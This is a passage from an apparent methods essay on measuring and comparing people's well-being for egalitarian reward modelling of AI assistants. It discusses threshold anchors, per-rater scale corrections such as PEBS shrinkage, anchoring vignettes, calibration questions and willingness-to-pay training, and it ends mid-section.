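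They also doubt that more surveys alone can settle the question. Someone who identifies well-being with happiness has a reason to put the zero in the middle of the scale, where people are neither happy nor unhappy, while someone who identifies it with people's own judgement of their lives has a reason to let each person choose the zero. As with the choice of what to compare, the builder has to settle the ethical question, here what well-being is, before writing the survey.

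If an aggregation rule needs a zero, the wording can change which option wins. Suppose one option gives two people scores of 10 and 4, and another gives both of them 6. Nash welfare multiplies the two people's scores, measured from the zero. With a zero at 1.26, the first option wins by 23.9 to 22.5. With a zero at 2.82, the second wins by 10.1 to 8.5. With a zero at 5.30, one person's score under the first option is negative, and the rule no longer works. Under maximin, the second option wins in all three cases.

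The same problem can arise with ratings of responses. "Better than no answer", "neither good nor bad" and "acceptable" sound like similar zero points, but a rater may put them at very different levels. A builder should choose one wording for all raters and check whether other wordings would change the outcome.

### Two thresholds give a mean and a spread

One threshold fixes the zero of a reward scale but not its unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a second threshold fixes the unit. In its model, the value of a response varies between judgements, following a normal distribution with mean r and spread s. Comparisons alone don't determine the zero or the unit in this model either.

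Now add a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "very good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgements that put the response above each one. The inverse of the normal distribution function turns these shares into z₁ and z₂, the distances from the thresholds up to the mean, measured in spreads. This gives two equations, r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one from the other removes r, and the solution is

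s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 93.3% of judgements put a response above the lower threshold and 30.9% put it above the upper, then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5. The spread is 2/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the mean is −1 + 1 × 1.5 = 0.5.

Placing the thresholds at −1 and 1 is a convention. With thresholds at 0 and 1 instead, the same response would have a mean of 0.75 and a spread of 0.5, but the mean would still lie three quarters of the way from the low threshold to the high one.

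The formulas are sensitive to extreme pass rates. If only 20 people judge the response and all of them happen to put it above the low threshold, z₁ is infinite. The formulas then give an estimated spread of 0 and an estimated mean of 1, even if most of the judgements fall below the high threshold. Fang and colleagues avoid relying on such small samples by fitting one neural network to many responses.

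The result also depends on assuming a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a second response with pass rates of 69.1% and 30.9% has a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. It does worse than the first response at the low threshold and equally well at the high one. The two responses have the same means and spreads as the two groups in the example of Bond and Lang's argument, so the exponential scale gives the second response the higher average. The pass rates cannot show which scale is right, because the difference comes from how far the best-rated judgements are above the high threshold.

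In experiments on four preference datasets, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from models. They scored responses with an existing reward model or one of two language-model judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, their best model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 78.7% for a model with means and spreads but no thresholds. Some of the improvement may come from the strong models' extra judgements, which the two comparison models did not receive.

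These experiments fix one scale for a pooled reward and do not compare people. The low threshold marks the worst quarter of the scored responses, which may all be acceptable or all be bad. The reward model, like other pooled models, treats disagreement as noise, so the spread cannot show whether Ben is the one who dislikes a response. Setting the thresholds at each person's own 25th and 75th percentiles would not solve this, because everyone would then fall below the low threshold equally often, however well the system served them.

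To compare people, the builder has to ask each of them about the same two described levels, which then serve as the low and high anchors in the formula given earlier. If z_low and z_high are the log-odds that a person says yes to each question about a response, its position between that person's thresholds is

z_low / (z_low − z_high)

Suppose Ben calls a response acceptable 88% of the time and very good 27% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and −1, so the response lies at 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, for him. If Ana's percentages are 73% and 27%, her log-odds are 1 and −1, and the response lies at 0.5 for her. Each person's choice noise again cancels if it is the same for both questions. If "acceptable" and "very good" each describe the same level for both people, Ana is worse off than Ben. In practice, nobody will rate one response a hundred times, so the builder would estimate the percentages by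 fitting a model to each person's ratings of many responses.

### How reliable are ratings?

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate and compare the same items. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in three categories, with five specialists and 50 paintings per category. Before rating, they studied example paintings for each score, which they could look at again at any time. They then scored each painting from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings on the same five qualities.

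Despite these examples, the experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Part of the difference in averages may be real, since experts in different categories judged different paintings, but the gap in extreme scores clearly reflects different uses of the scale. Under maximin, these scoring habits can determine who counts as worst off, so ratings need the statistical corrections described later.

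The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs they compared directly, but on only 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into choices between the same pairs.

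Comparisons took about 108 hours in total, against seven for the ratings, mostly because each expert compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings. Greater agreement is also not always an advantage. Experts judging technique may be trying to find a common answer, but people judging an assistant's responses may want different things, and a builder should not choose a method because it makes their preferences look alike.

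Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better for ordering the paintings and ratings are better for fixing the scale. They chose a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, used them as fixed points, and placed the others by comparison. Scores from two statistical methods differed by 0.16 points on average with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. This supports using a few reliable ratings to anchor many comparisons. The fixed points give the panel a common scale for paintings, but they do not show whether one expert's 4 means as much satisfaction as another's.

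### When to ask for both

Fageot and colleagues tested a mix of ratings and comparisons in simulations with a fixed budget. The mix had no advantage when a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget, the simulation chose items at random, and all items mattered equally. In another simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, accuracy mattered most for the best items, and the early ratings determined which items to compare. With the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 for either method alone and over 0.9 for a mix. A mix that used only 10% of the budget on one of the two methods did almost as well.

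*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an algorithm that chooses between thumbs-up ratings and comparisons after each answer. It aims to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants. Ratings are useful early on for sorting good items from bad, and comparisons later for separating the best. In simulations, the algorithm beat the existing methods it was tested against.

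Goldberger and Rudi note that ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the items' average value. They designed their algorithm to avoid collecting this information because it is useless for picking the best few items. Egalitarian aggregation does require it, since a builder comparing Ana with Ben needs to know the average for each of them. The builder should therefore keep collecting some ratings from every person, even when that person's ranking of the responses is already clear. Goldberger and Rudi also warn that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, so ratings provide this information only to the extent that raters share a standard.

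### A recommended questionnaire

For most systems, two threshold questions and some comparisons seem a better choice than a long scale. The wording should match what the builder has decided to compare. For an assistant that gives practical help, it could be:

1. "Suppose you had asked this question. Would this answer be good enough to use?" (yes or no)
2. "Does it give you everything you needed?" (yes or no)
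3. "Which of these two answers would you rather have received?" (first, second or no preference)

The first two questions give each person a low and a high threshold, which set that person's zero and unit. They also let the builder report the share of usable answers without assuming anything about spacing. Both are about what the answer does for the rater, which leaves less room for interpretation than "Is this a 3 or a 4?" Neither is about how easily the rater could find help elsewhere, so people don't get a different zero just because they have good alternatives.

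Raters should answer the first two questions about all their responses before they see any pairs, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, so that the comparisons cannot influence the ratings. The builder can then use most of the comparisons on pairs whose responses received the same two answers, since the ratings already suggest an order for the rest. A few comparisons across the thresholds are still useful as a check, because a rater who often prefers responses they called unusable to ones they called usable may have misunderstood the question.

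Every rater should also judge the reference response and a common set of other responses. Ratings of the reference response show whether "good enough to use" is above or below the zero used for measuring gains, and ratings of the common set help correct for differences between raters. Repeating some questions later in the session helps measure each rater's noise. Zhao and colleagues repeated ten paintings and thirty pairs for each expert.

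In a pilot, the builder should test at least two wordings of the first question and ask raters to explain some of their answers. If different people turn out to be worst off under "good enough to use" than under "acceptable", the builder has to decide which wording better describes the standard the system should meet for people. The builder should make that decision before collecting the rest of the data.

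## Correcting for people who use a rating scale differently

Clear wording and labels reduce differences in how people use a rating scale but don't eliminate them. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same hundred answers from 0 to 100, and Ana's ratings average 70 while Ben's average 30. Ben may be a harsh rater who gives 30 to answers that suit him well, or the assistant may serve him badly. He has a claim to priority under an egalitarian rule only in the second case.

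A simple model separates the two explanations:

rating_i(y) = b_i + a_i·u_i(y)

Here u_i(y) is how good response y is for person i on a scale that everyone shares, b_i is the rater's offset and a_i is the rater's slope. If both slopes are 1, Ben's average of 30 fits an offset of 0 and an average level of 30 just as well as an offset of −40 and an average level of 70. More ratings from Ben would make his average more precise, but they would not show how much of the gap between his average and Ana's comes from his offset.

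### Standardising each rater's scores

The usual correction is to subtract a rater's average from each of their ratings, then divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting removes the rater's offset, and dividing removes their slope. The correction also removes real differences in how well the assistant serves people. Ana's and Ben's standardised ratings both average 0, even if every answer was useless to Ben.

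Standardising therefore assumes that the assistant serves everyone equally well on average and that its quality varies equally for everyone. An egalitarian builder collects ratings to test the first assumption. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) rejects the method for surveys because it confuses differences in scale use with true differences. Subtracting each person's average without dividing by the spread has the same defect.

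Standardising is more useful with a fixed baseline. The builder can compute each person's average and standard deviation from their ratings of an old policy, then use these to standardise their ratings of a new one. A person's new average then measures their gain over the old policy in standard deviations, so choosing the policy with the highest minimum average is gain-based maximin with the old policy as the reference. This hides any inequality under the old policy. The standard deviation is also a doubtful unit, because it is large for someone whom the old policy served very unevenly, which makes their gains look small and leads the rule to favour them.

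Standardising is easiest to justify when raters judge a common quality and receive their items at random, as conference reviewers might. Over enough papers, every reviewer would see the same average quality, so a low average score would indicate a harsh reviewer. But a reviewer with five papers may have received a weak batch. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

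### Fitting an offset and a slope to each rater

A statistical model need not assume equal averages if it includes a separate estimate of each answer's quality. A rater who happened to receive poor answers then doesn't look harsh for giving them low scores.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes this estimate from a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method first fits a straight line to each person's ratings:

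rating_i(y) = a_i·r(y) + b_i + noise

The reward r(y) is the same for all raters, while the slope and offset are personal. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the second step pulls each personal estimate towards the population's:

a_i(shrunk) = ω_i·a_i(own) + (1 − ω_i)·a(population)

ω_i = τ² / (τ² + V_i)

In these formulas, τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V_i is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated slope, which falls as the rater gives more ratings. Raj estimates τ² by subtracting the variance that sampling error would produce from the variance of the fitted slopes. The same method applies to the offset, with its own variances.

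The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses from 0 to 100. On this data, Raj estimates τ² for the offsets at about 116 and the noise variance at about 552, so V_i for the offset is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. The weight on a person's own offset is then 0.51 after five ratings and 0.81 after twenty. If Ben's own line puts his offset 40 points below the population's, the method places it about 20 points below after five ratings and 32 after twenty.

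Raj compared how well four methods predicted ratings that they had not seen, for 1,394 people with at least six ratings each:

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without any calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the common line. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when the test left out whole conversations. On PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, the error was 9.66% lower than with a common line.

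The method needs at least five ratings per person. With about three, it did worse than the common line, while separate lines without shrinkage needed twenty to match the common line. The method also increased the error for 28.1% of raters. It moves the lines of people with few ratings furthest towards the population's line, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters in case they are the ones with few ratings.

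None of this changes how accurately the model predicts which of two responses a person prefers. If r(y) is higher than r(y′), then a_i·r(y) + b_i is higher than a_i·r(y′) + b_i for any positive slope, so the model still predicts that the person prefers y. In Raj's test, pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with either the common line or shrinkage, even though one rater's shrunk slope was slightly negative, which could have reversed some predictions. A builder who checks reward models only by pairwise accuracy, the usual practice, will therefore never notice a wrong offset.

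### Why better predictions don't show who is worse off

PEBS predicts the rating a person will give, which is a different task from working out what that rating means. If Ben keeps giving 30s, 30 is a good prediction whether he rates harshly or is being served badly.

Raj's ablations suggest that much of the improvement comes from learning each rater's usual level. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced error by 7.46%, compared with 8.58% for the full method, and the offsets still helped after Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Raj also says that the differences in slope on PRISM come mainly from differences in what people value and much less from noise in their ratings. Removing these slope differences would remove some of the disagreement that the builder wants to respect.

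To compare people, a builder might invert the fitted line by computing (rating − b_i)/a_i for each rating. Under the model's equation, the result is r(y) plus noise, so Ana and Ben have the same expected score for every response, which is the score from the pooled reward model. If Ben dislikes something the assistant does in every answer, his dislike becomes part of b_i and the inversion removes it. Assuming one shared quality is harmless when raters grade exam essays, but it is a poor starting point for an egalitarian rule because it rules out lasting differences in how well the same answers serve different people.

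Giving each person a separate reward model does not solve the problem, because raising that model's unknown constant and lowering the offset by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

### Unknown thresholds

Yes-or-no ratings have the same ambiguity. In the threshold model given earlier, a person's answers reveal only the gap r_i(y) − t_i between their reward and their threshold. Suppose Ana says yes to a typical answer 70% of the time and Ben 30% of the time. Then r_i(y) − t_i is 0.85 for Ana and −0.85 for Ben. Ben's rewards may be 1.7 points lower than Ana's, or his threshold 1.7 points higher, and the answers fit both explanations equally well.

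Software will still return a number, because most fitting methods add a prior that penalizes values far from zero. In Fageot and colleagues' model, which uses one threshold for all raters, the data depend only on differences, so the prior alone determines the position of the zero when the model has no further information about the items.

With a separate threshold for each person, the prior would also settle who is worse off. Let σ_r² and σ_t² be the prior variances for a person's reward and threshold. The fit that keeps r − t at −0.85 with the smallest penalty puts Ben's reward at

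−0.85 × σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_t²)

With equal variances, half of Ben's low score counts as bad service and half as a high standard. If the builder lets thresholds vary only a little, nearly all of it counts as bad service, and if they can vary a lot, almost none does. Choosing these variances for an egalitarian rule therefore means judging how far to believe complaints.

### What ratings reveal when scales can have any shape

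The corrections so far assume that scores are linear in true quality or follow a particular threshold model. Wang and Shah ask what can still be learned from the scores if each reviewer may distort true quality in any way that keeps better items above worse ones. Two items that one reviewer scores 2 and 3 might then get 1 and 9 from another.

Their basic case has two reviewers and two items. Each reviewer rates one item, assigned at random, and the task is to name the better item. They prove that no deterministic rule, such as always picking the item with the higher score, beats a coin toss for every possible distortion. But a randomized rule does, by picking the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w(d))/2, where d is the gap between the scores and w is any function that rises from 0 towards 1, such as d/(1 + d).

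Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item and the strict reviewer gets the worse one, the better item scores 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, and the rule picks the better item 72% of the time. If they swap items, the better item scores 0.3 and the worse one 0.7, and the rule is right only 36% of the time. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 54% of the time overall. It works because, whatever the reviewers' scales, the gap favours the better item more in one assignment than it favours the worse item in the other, and the rule is more likely to pick the higher-scored item when the gap is larger.

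The result shows that uncalibrated scores can contain more information than each reviewer's ranking, contrary to common belief. But it helps little with Ana and Ben, because the proof requires each item to have one true quality and to be assigned to reviewers at random. The builder wants to compare how well off two people are, and nobody can randomly assign Ben's situation to Ana for her to rate on her scale.

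### Rescaling with two common items

A builder can address this problem by having both people rate something whose true level is the same for both. Differences between their ratings can then come only from scale use and error.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate a poor common item and a good one, and also two candidate responses, P and Q. Ana gives the common items 20 and 80, while Ben, who avoids the ends of the scale, gives them 40 and 60. The formula given earlier for a low and a high anchor then places each rating between the person's own ratings of the two common items:

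| Item | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, rescaled | Ben, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor common item | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Good common item | 80 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Response P | 65 | 44 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Response Q | 41 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

On the raw ratings, maximin picks P, because its lowest rating is 44 and Q's is 41. On the rescaled ratings it picks Q, whose lowest score is 0.35, against 0.20 for P. Ben's 44 is a low rating for him, since he gives 40 to something poor among the common items.

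Ana and Ben both average 50 over the two common items, so correcting only the offset, by subtracting those averages, leaves P ahead. The whole change in the result comes from correcting the slope. Ben's ratings of the common items are only 20 points apart, so a small error in either one changes his rescaled scores a lot.

The formula assumes that equal distances on a person's scale represent equal differences in value. Without that assumption, we can still tell whether a person rates a response above or below each common item. That isn't enough to compare the minimums of P and Q here, because both people rate both responses between the poor item and the good one. A third common item could make the comparison possible. If Ana rates it 38 and Ben rates it 46, both put Q above it, while Ben puts P below it, so Q has the higher minimum without any assumption about spacing.

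### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have used this approach for two decades. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) ask people to rate themselves and then use the same answer options to rate several imaginary people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Both forms of correction in the P and Q example come from their paper.

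In their best-known test, they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The options ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Each of the five vignettes described someone without clean drinking water. In the one showing the most say, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to fix the problem. In the one showing the least, Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

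In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more political influence than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having some say. About 40% of them rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes. A statistical version of the correction, controlling for age, sex and education, moved the difference from 0.67 standard deviations in China's favour to 0.36 in Mexico's.

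A second test checked the method against an objective measure. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, self-reports showed no difference in eyesight between the two countries, but an eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. After King and colleagues used vignettes to correct the self-reports, these also showed considerably worse eyesight in China. This is strong support for the method, but it shows only that the correction moved a comparison between two countries in the right direction, not that it works for each person.

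The statistical version saves money by asking only some respondents about the vignettes and predicting everyone's thresholds from characteristics such as country, age and education. But it assigns the same thresholds to two raters with the same characteristics, even if one is much harsher.

### Whether vignettes mean the same to everyone

King and colleagues state two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale for themselves as they do for the people in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. In one pretest, the researchers considered describing a healthy person as able to run 20 kilometres, but some participants in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would want to run that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

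Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) devised tests of both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*. One test checks whether the perceived gap between two vignettes varies systematically between kinds of people. If it does, those people cannot all be seeing the same two levels. To test response consistency, they used objective measures of health to work out how people use the scale when rating themselves, then compared this with how the same people rate the vignettes. Among older people in England, they rejected both assumptions for physical and for cognitive functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

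The test of vignette equivalence can miss the error that matters most for a maximin rule. If one group sees every vignette as ten points worse than another group does, the gaps between vignettes are the same for both groups, so the test detects no problem. The correction would still wrongly shift everyone in that group by ten points.

Other evidence is also discouraging. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, a study of people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries, found violations of both assumptions. In some of the countries, age, sex and education affected how people understood the vignettes about mobility. Earlier results from Europe and the United States were mixed. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that many vignettes have been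 used in surveys without a formal test of the assumptions. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, found that image vignettes satisfied response consistency better than text and took less time, but different groups still interpreted them differently.

### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues try to avoid these problems by adding common items that have nothing to do with anyone's life. Their calibration questions include "How dark is this circle?", asked about three shades of grey and answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider has no physical units, so each person decides what counts as a 40, but everyone sees the same circle. The survey had nine such visual questions and nine vignettes, and the analysis covered 3,358 online workers in the United States.

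The model gives each person a shifter (the offset) and a stretcher (the slope). Benjamin and colleagues estimate them by fitting a line to each person's answers against the average answer to each question. Both varied widely. A person one standard deviation above the average in offset gave ratings about 8 points higher, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Straight lines fitted reasonably well, which is some evidence against Wang and Shah's view that real distortions are far more complicated. But the clearest evidence comes from group averages and from a follow-up survey with many more questions, and a conference reviewer gives too few scores to provide comparable evidence.

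People who gave high ratings to the calibration questions also tended to report higher well-being. The correlation was 0.12 for the visual questions and 0.39 for the vignettes. It may be higher for the vignettes because they capture more of the scale use that matters for well-being questions, or because people fill the gaps in a vignette with details from their own lives. In the second case, the correction would treat some of a person's real misfortune as a habit of giving low scores.

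Visual questions avoid that danger but correct for less of the variation in scale use. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of this variation is general, meaning it applies across topics from circles to crime. The rest is specific to a topic, so questions about circles cannot reveal it. Scale use also changes over time. Over a typical gap of seven weeks, about 89% of the variation in slopes persisted but only 55% of the variation in offsets did, so a builder who measures Ben's offset once cannot keep using it for a year.

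As a check, respondents rated their own height on the slider and also gave it in feet and inches. The standardised coefficient linking the two, which would ideally be 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction. For weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of these large improvements comes from removing random error from the estimated spread of the ratings, so they overstate the effect of correcting for scale use alone. In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two reviewers rate the work very highly. One of them, Caspar Kaiser, calls it a major methodological innovation and, according to The Unjournal, wants more diverse and reliable samples.

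### Correcting a group is easier than correcting a person

Benjamin and colleagues consider correction at the individual level "unlikely to be fruitful", which is the most important warning for an egalitarian builder. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated slope was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. The correction divides by this slope. If Ben's true slope is 0.5 and a typical error lowers the estimate to 0.23, his corrected score will be more than twice as far from the centre of the scale as it should be. Among thousands of people, the lowest corrected score could easily belong to someone with a badly estimated slope.

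They therefore estimate averages and other summaries for whole populations, where individual errors largely cancel. A builder can do something similar by applying maximin to a few large groups, but this protects only people whose group shares their problem. Demographics explained just 7% of the variation in offsets and 14% in slopes, and Raj likewise found that characteristics such as age, region and education could not replace personal calibration. Most differences in scale use are between people in the same demographic group, and many differences in how well the assistant serves people may be too.

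If the builder does need scores for individuals, they can use Raj's shrinkage formula with the average rating of each common item in place of the pooled reward. If the items work as intended, each has the same true level for everybody, so the fitted offset contains no dissatisfaction with the assistant. With the variances from the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, 18 items would give a weight of about 0.8 to a person's own offset and a little over a half to their own slope. Shrinkage prevents the most extreme corrections but leaves unusual raters partly uncorrected, so a very harsh rater would still look somewhat worse served than they are and would get some undeserved priority.

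### Choosing common items for an assistant

A text that two people both rate is not necessarily a common item. An answer about tenancy law that is perfect for Ben may be useless to Ana, who is a lawyer. Their ratings of it should differ, and using it as an anchor would erase that difference.

A vignette can specify the user as well as the answer, as in this example: "Sam cannot afford a lawyer and asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The assistant gives the correct notice period but does not say where to complain if the landlord ignores it. How well did this answer serve Sam?" Ana and Ben then judge the same person's situation, using the same scale as for their own answers. The description should include what Sam knows and what is at stake, so that raters assume fewer details based on their own lives.

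The items should cover the low end of the scale especially well. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, many demographic groups gave similar ratings to items with an average near 70 but diverged on items with an average near 55. King and colleagues note that vignettes help only where they divide up people's self-ratings. Maximin depends on the lowest scores, so three vignettes about answers ranging from harmful to barely usable would help more than three about good answers.

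A pilot can test response consistency more directly than most health surveys can. Benjamin and colleagues credit the economist Angus Deaton with the observation that people should give their own situation the same rating as a vignette that describes it. A builder can take an answer that Ben received, present his request and circumstances as those of an imaginary user, and ask him some weeks later to rate the answer for that user. If he rates it 60 after rating it 30 for himself, he judges answers to his own requests by a different standard, and the vignettes will not correct his ratings properly.

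## Measuring strength of preference in money

A harsh rater and a lenient one may mean different things by a score of 30, but both know what ten dollars will buy. Economists therefore often measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, which for two responses is the most money a person would give to get the better one instead of the worse.

### When a payment measures a gain

In Fleurbaey's formal definition, the willingness to pay w for a change is the payment that leaves a person exactly as well off as before. If person i has m dollars and switches from response y to response y′, then

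U_i(m − w, y′) = U_i(m, y)

To turn w into the size of a gain, we have to know how much w dollars matter to this person. The usual assumption is that utility is quasilinear in money. Every dollar then adds the same amount λ_i, whichever response the person gets and however much money they have left:

U_i(m, y) = u_i(y) + λ_i·m

Substituting this into the definition gives

w = (u_i(y′) − u_i(y)) / λ_i

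The payment equals the difference in how much the person values the two responses, divided by how much they value a dollar. Comparisons give the same difference divided by the person's choice noise τ_i. The value of a dollar is easier to correct for than choice noise, because a builder can learn something about it from the person's income.

The assumption is reasonable for small sums but fails when a payment takes a large part of what someone has. Suppose Ben has $100 to spend and his utility is the natural logarithm of the money he has left. He would pay $9.50 for an improvement worth 0.1 and $63 for one worth 1, so an improvement ten times as large raises his payment less than sevenfold. He would pay $86 for an improvement worth 2, and he could never pay more than $100. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*,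 notes that people might give up everything they own to avoid a large risk of sudden death, and that money measures can become undefined in such cases. Payments are therefore least informative about the worst answers, such as a dangerously wrong drug dose.

### Why comparisons cannot settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, applied willingness to pay to language models. They worry that tuning improves a model on some prompts and makes it worse on others. In one of their training runs, the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of the prompts they tracked. Somebody has to decide which improvements are worth which losses, and a record of wins isn't enough to decide that. In their illustration, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, worth 100 points, but loses two comparisons out of three because its rival has slightly better style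 on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 points on each.

They prove that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. One developer may care more about prompt 1 and another more about prompt 2. The developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they supply identical data, and the algorithm returns the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

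The theorem assumes that comparisons are free of noise. Using a Bradley–Terry model is an attempt to get around it by inferring the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum answer that people will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are nearly equal, even though much more is at stake in the medical case. This criticism of using choice noise to measure strength of preference seems right to me. Their further point, that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, is weaker because a reward model also learns from similar pairs.

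 Their remedy is to ask for the payment w and fit rewards that minimise

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the judgements. They prove that with enough data and quasilinear utility, the model with the highest average reward is then the most preferred one.

### What the payment data showed

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot responses. The labellers reported that naming a payment made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10% longer. They put a high value (6.34) on getting a full answer about data structures instead of the error text "#NAME?", and a low value (0.13) on getting the better of two accurate answers about the nuclear family.

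A model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The test favours the first model because it was trained to predict payments, but the result still shows that the payments are not just noise.

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum checked which model each training method would favour. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that tunes a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% for payments and 33.33% for DPO, with ties counted as correct for both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups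 and expanded one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be somewhat smaller.

In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact preference strengths, training on them gave an average reward 50% higher than DPO did. With the labellers' real data, the advantage was smaller and uneven:

| Test of a tuned 7-billion-parameter model | DPO | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
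| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments hardly changes how often the model gets a pair right, but the pairs it gets right have more at stake. It does clearly worse on differences in style. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided which differences were important and which were only stylistic. An egalitarian should be wary of that division, because plain wording may be a matter of taste for Ana but determine whether Ben understands an answer.

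### One developer's preference is not many people's

Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising a single preference, the developer's, rather than aggregating preferences across people. Several features of their method that are harmless for that purpose cause problems for maximin.

Payments measure differences, so they leave the levels open. Another theorem in the paper states that two reward functions represent the same preference exactly when

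r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x)

with a positive multiplier a and any constant b(x) for each prompt. Adding 3 to all of Ben's rewards changes none of his payments, just as it changed none of his comparisons. What payments do add is a multiplier that stays the same across prompts. A builder can therefore average one person's gains over a tax question and a recipe, even if that person chooses more erratically on one of them.

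The next difficulty is that Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this by the theorem, which allows any one multiplier for one preference, but this step uses a different multiplier for each person. Suppose Ana would pay $2, $4 and $6 for three improvements and Ben would pay $10, $20 and $30. After the division, both have scores of 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67. The division has removed a distortion if Ben is simply richer, but if he has five times as much at stake, it has removed the difference that the payments were supposed to measure. In either case, the dollar is no longer a common unit.

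The dataset also cannot show how people differ, because only one labeller judged each training example. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time. A builder who wants to compare people would need them to judge the same pairs.

### A dollar is worth more to Ben

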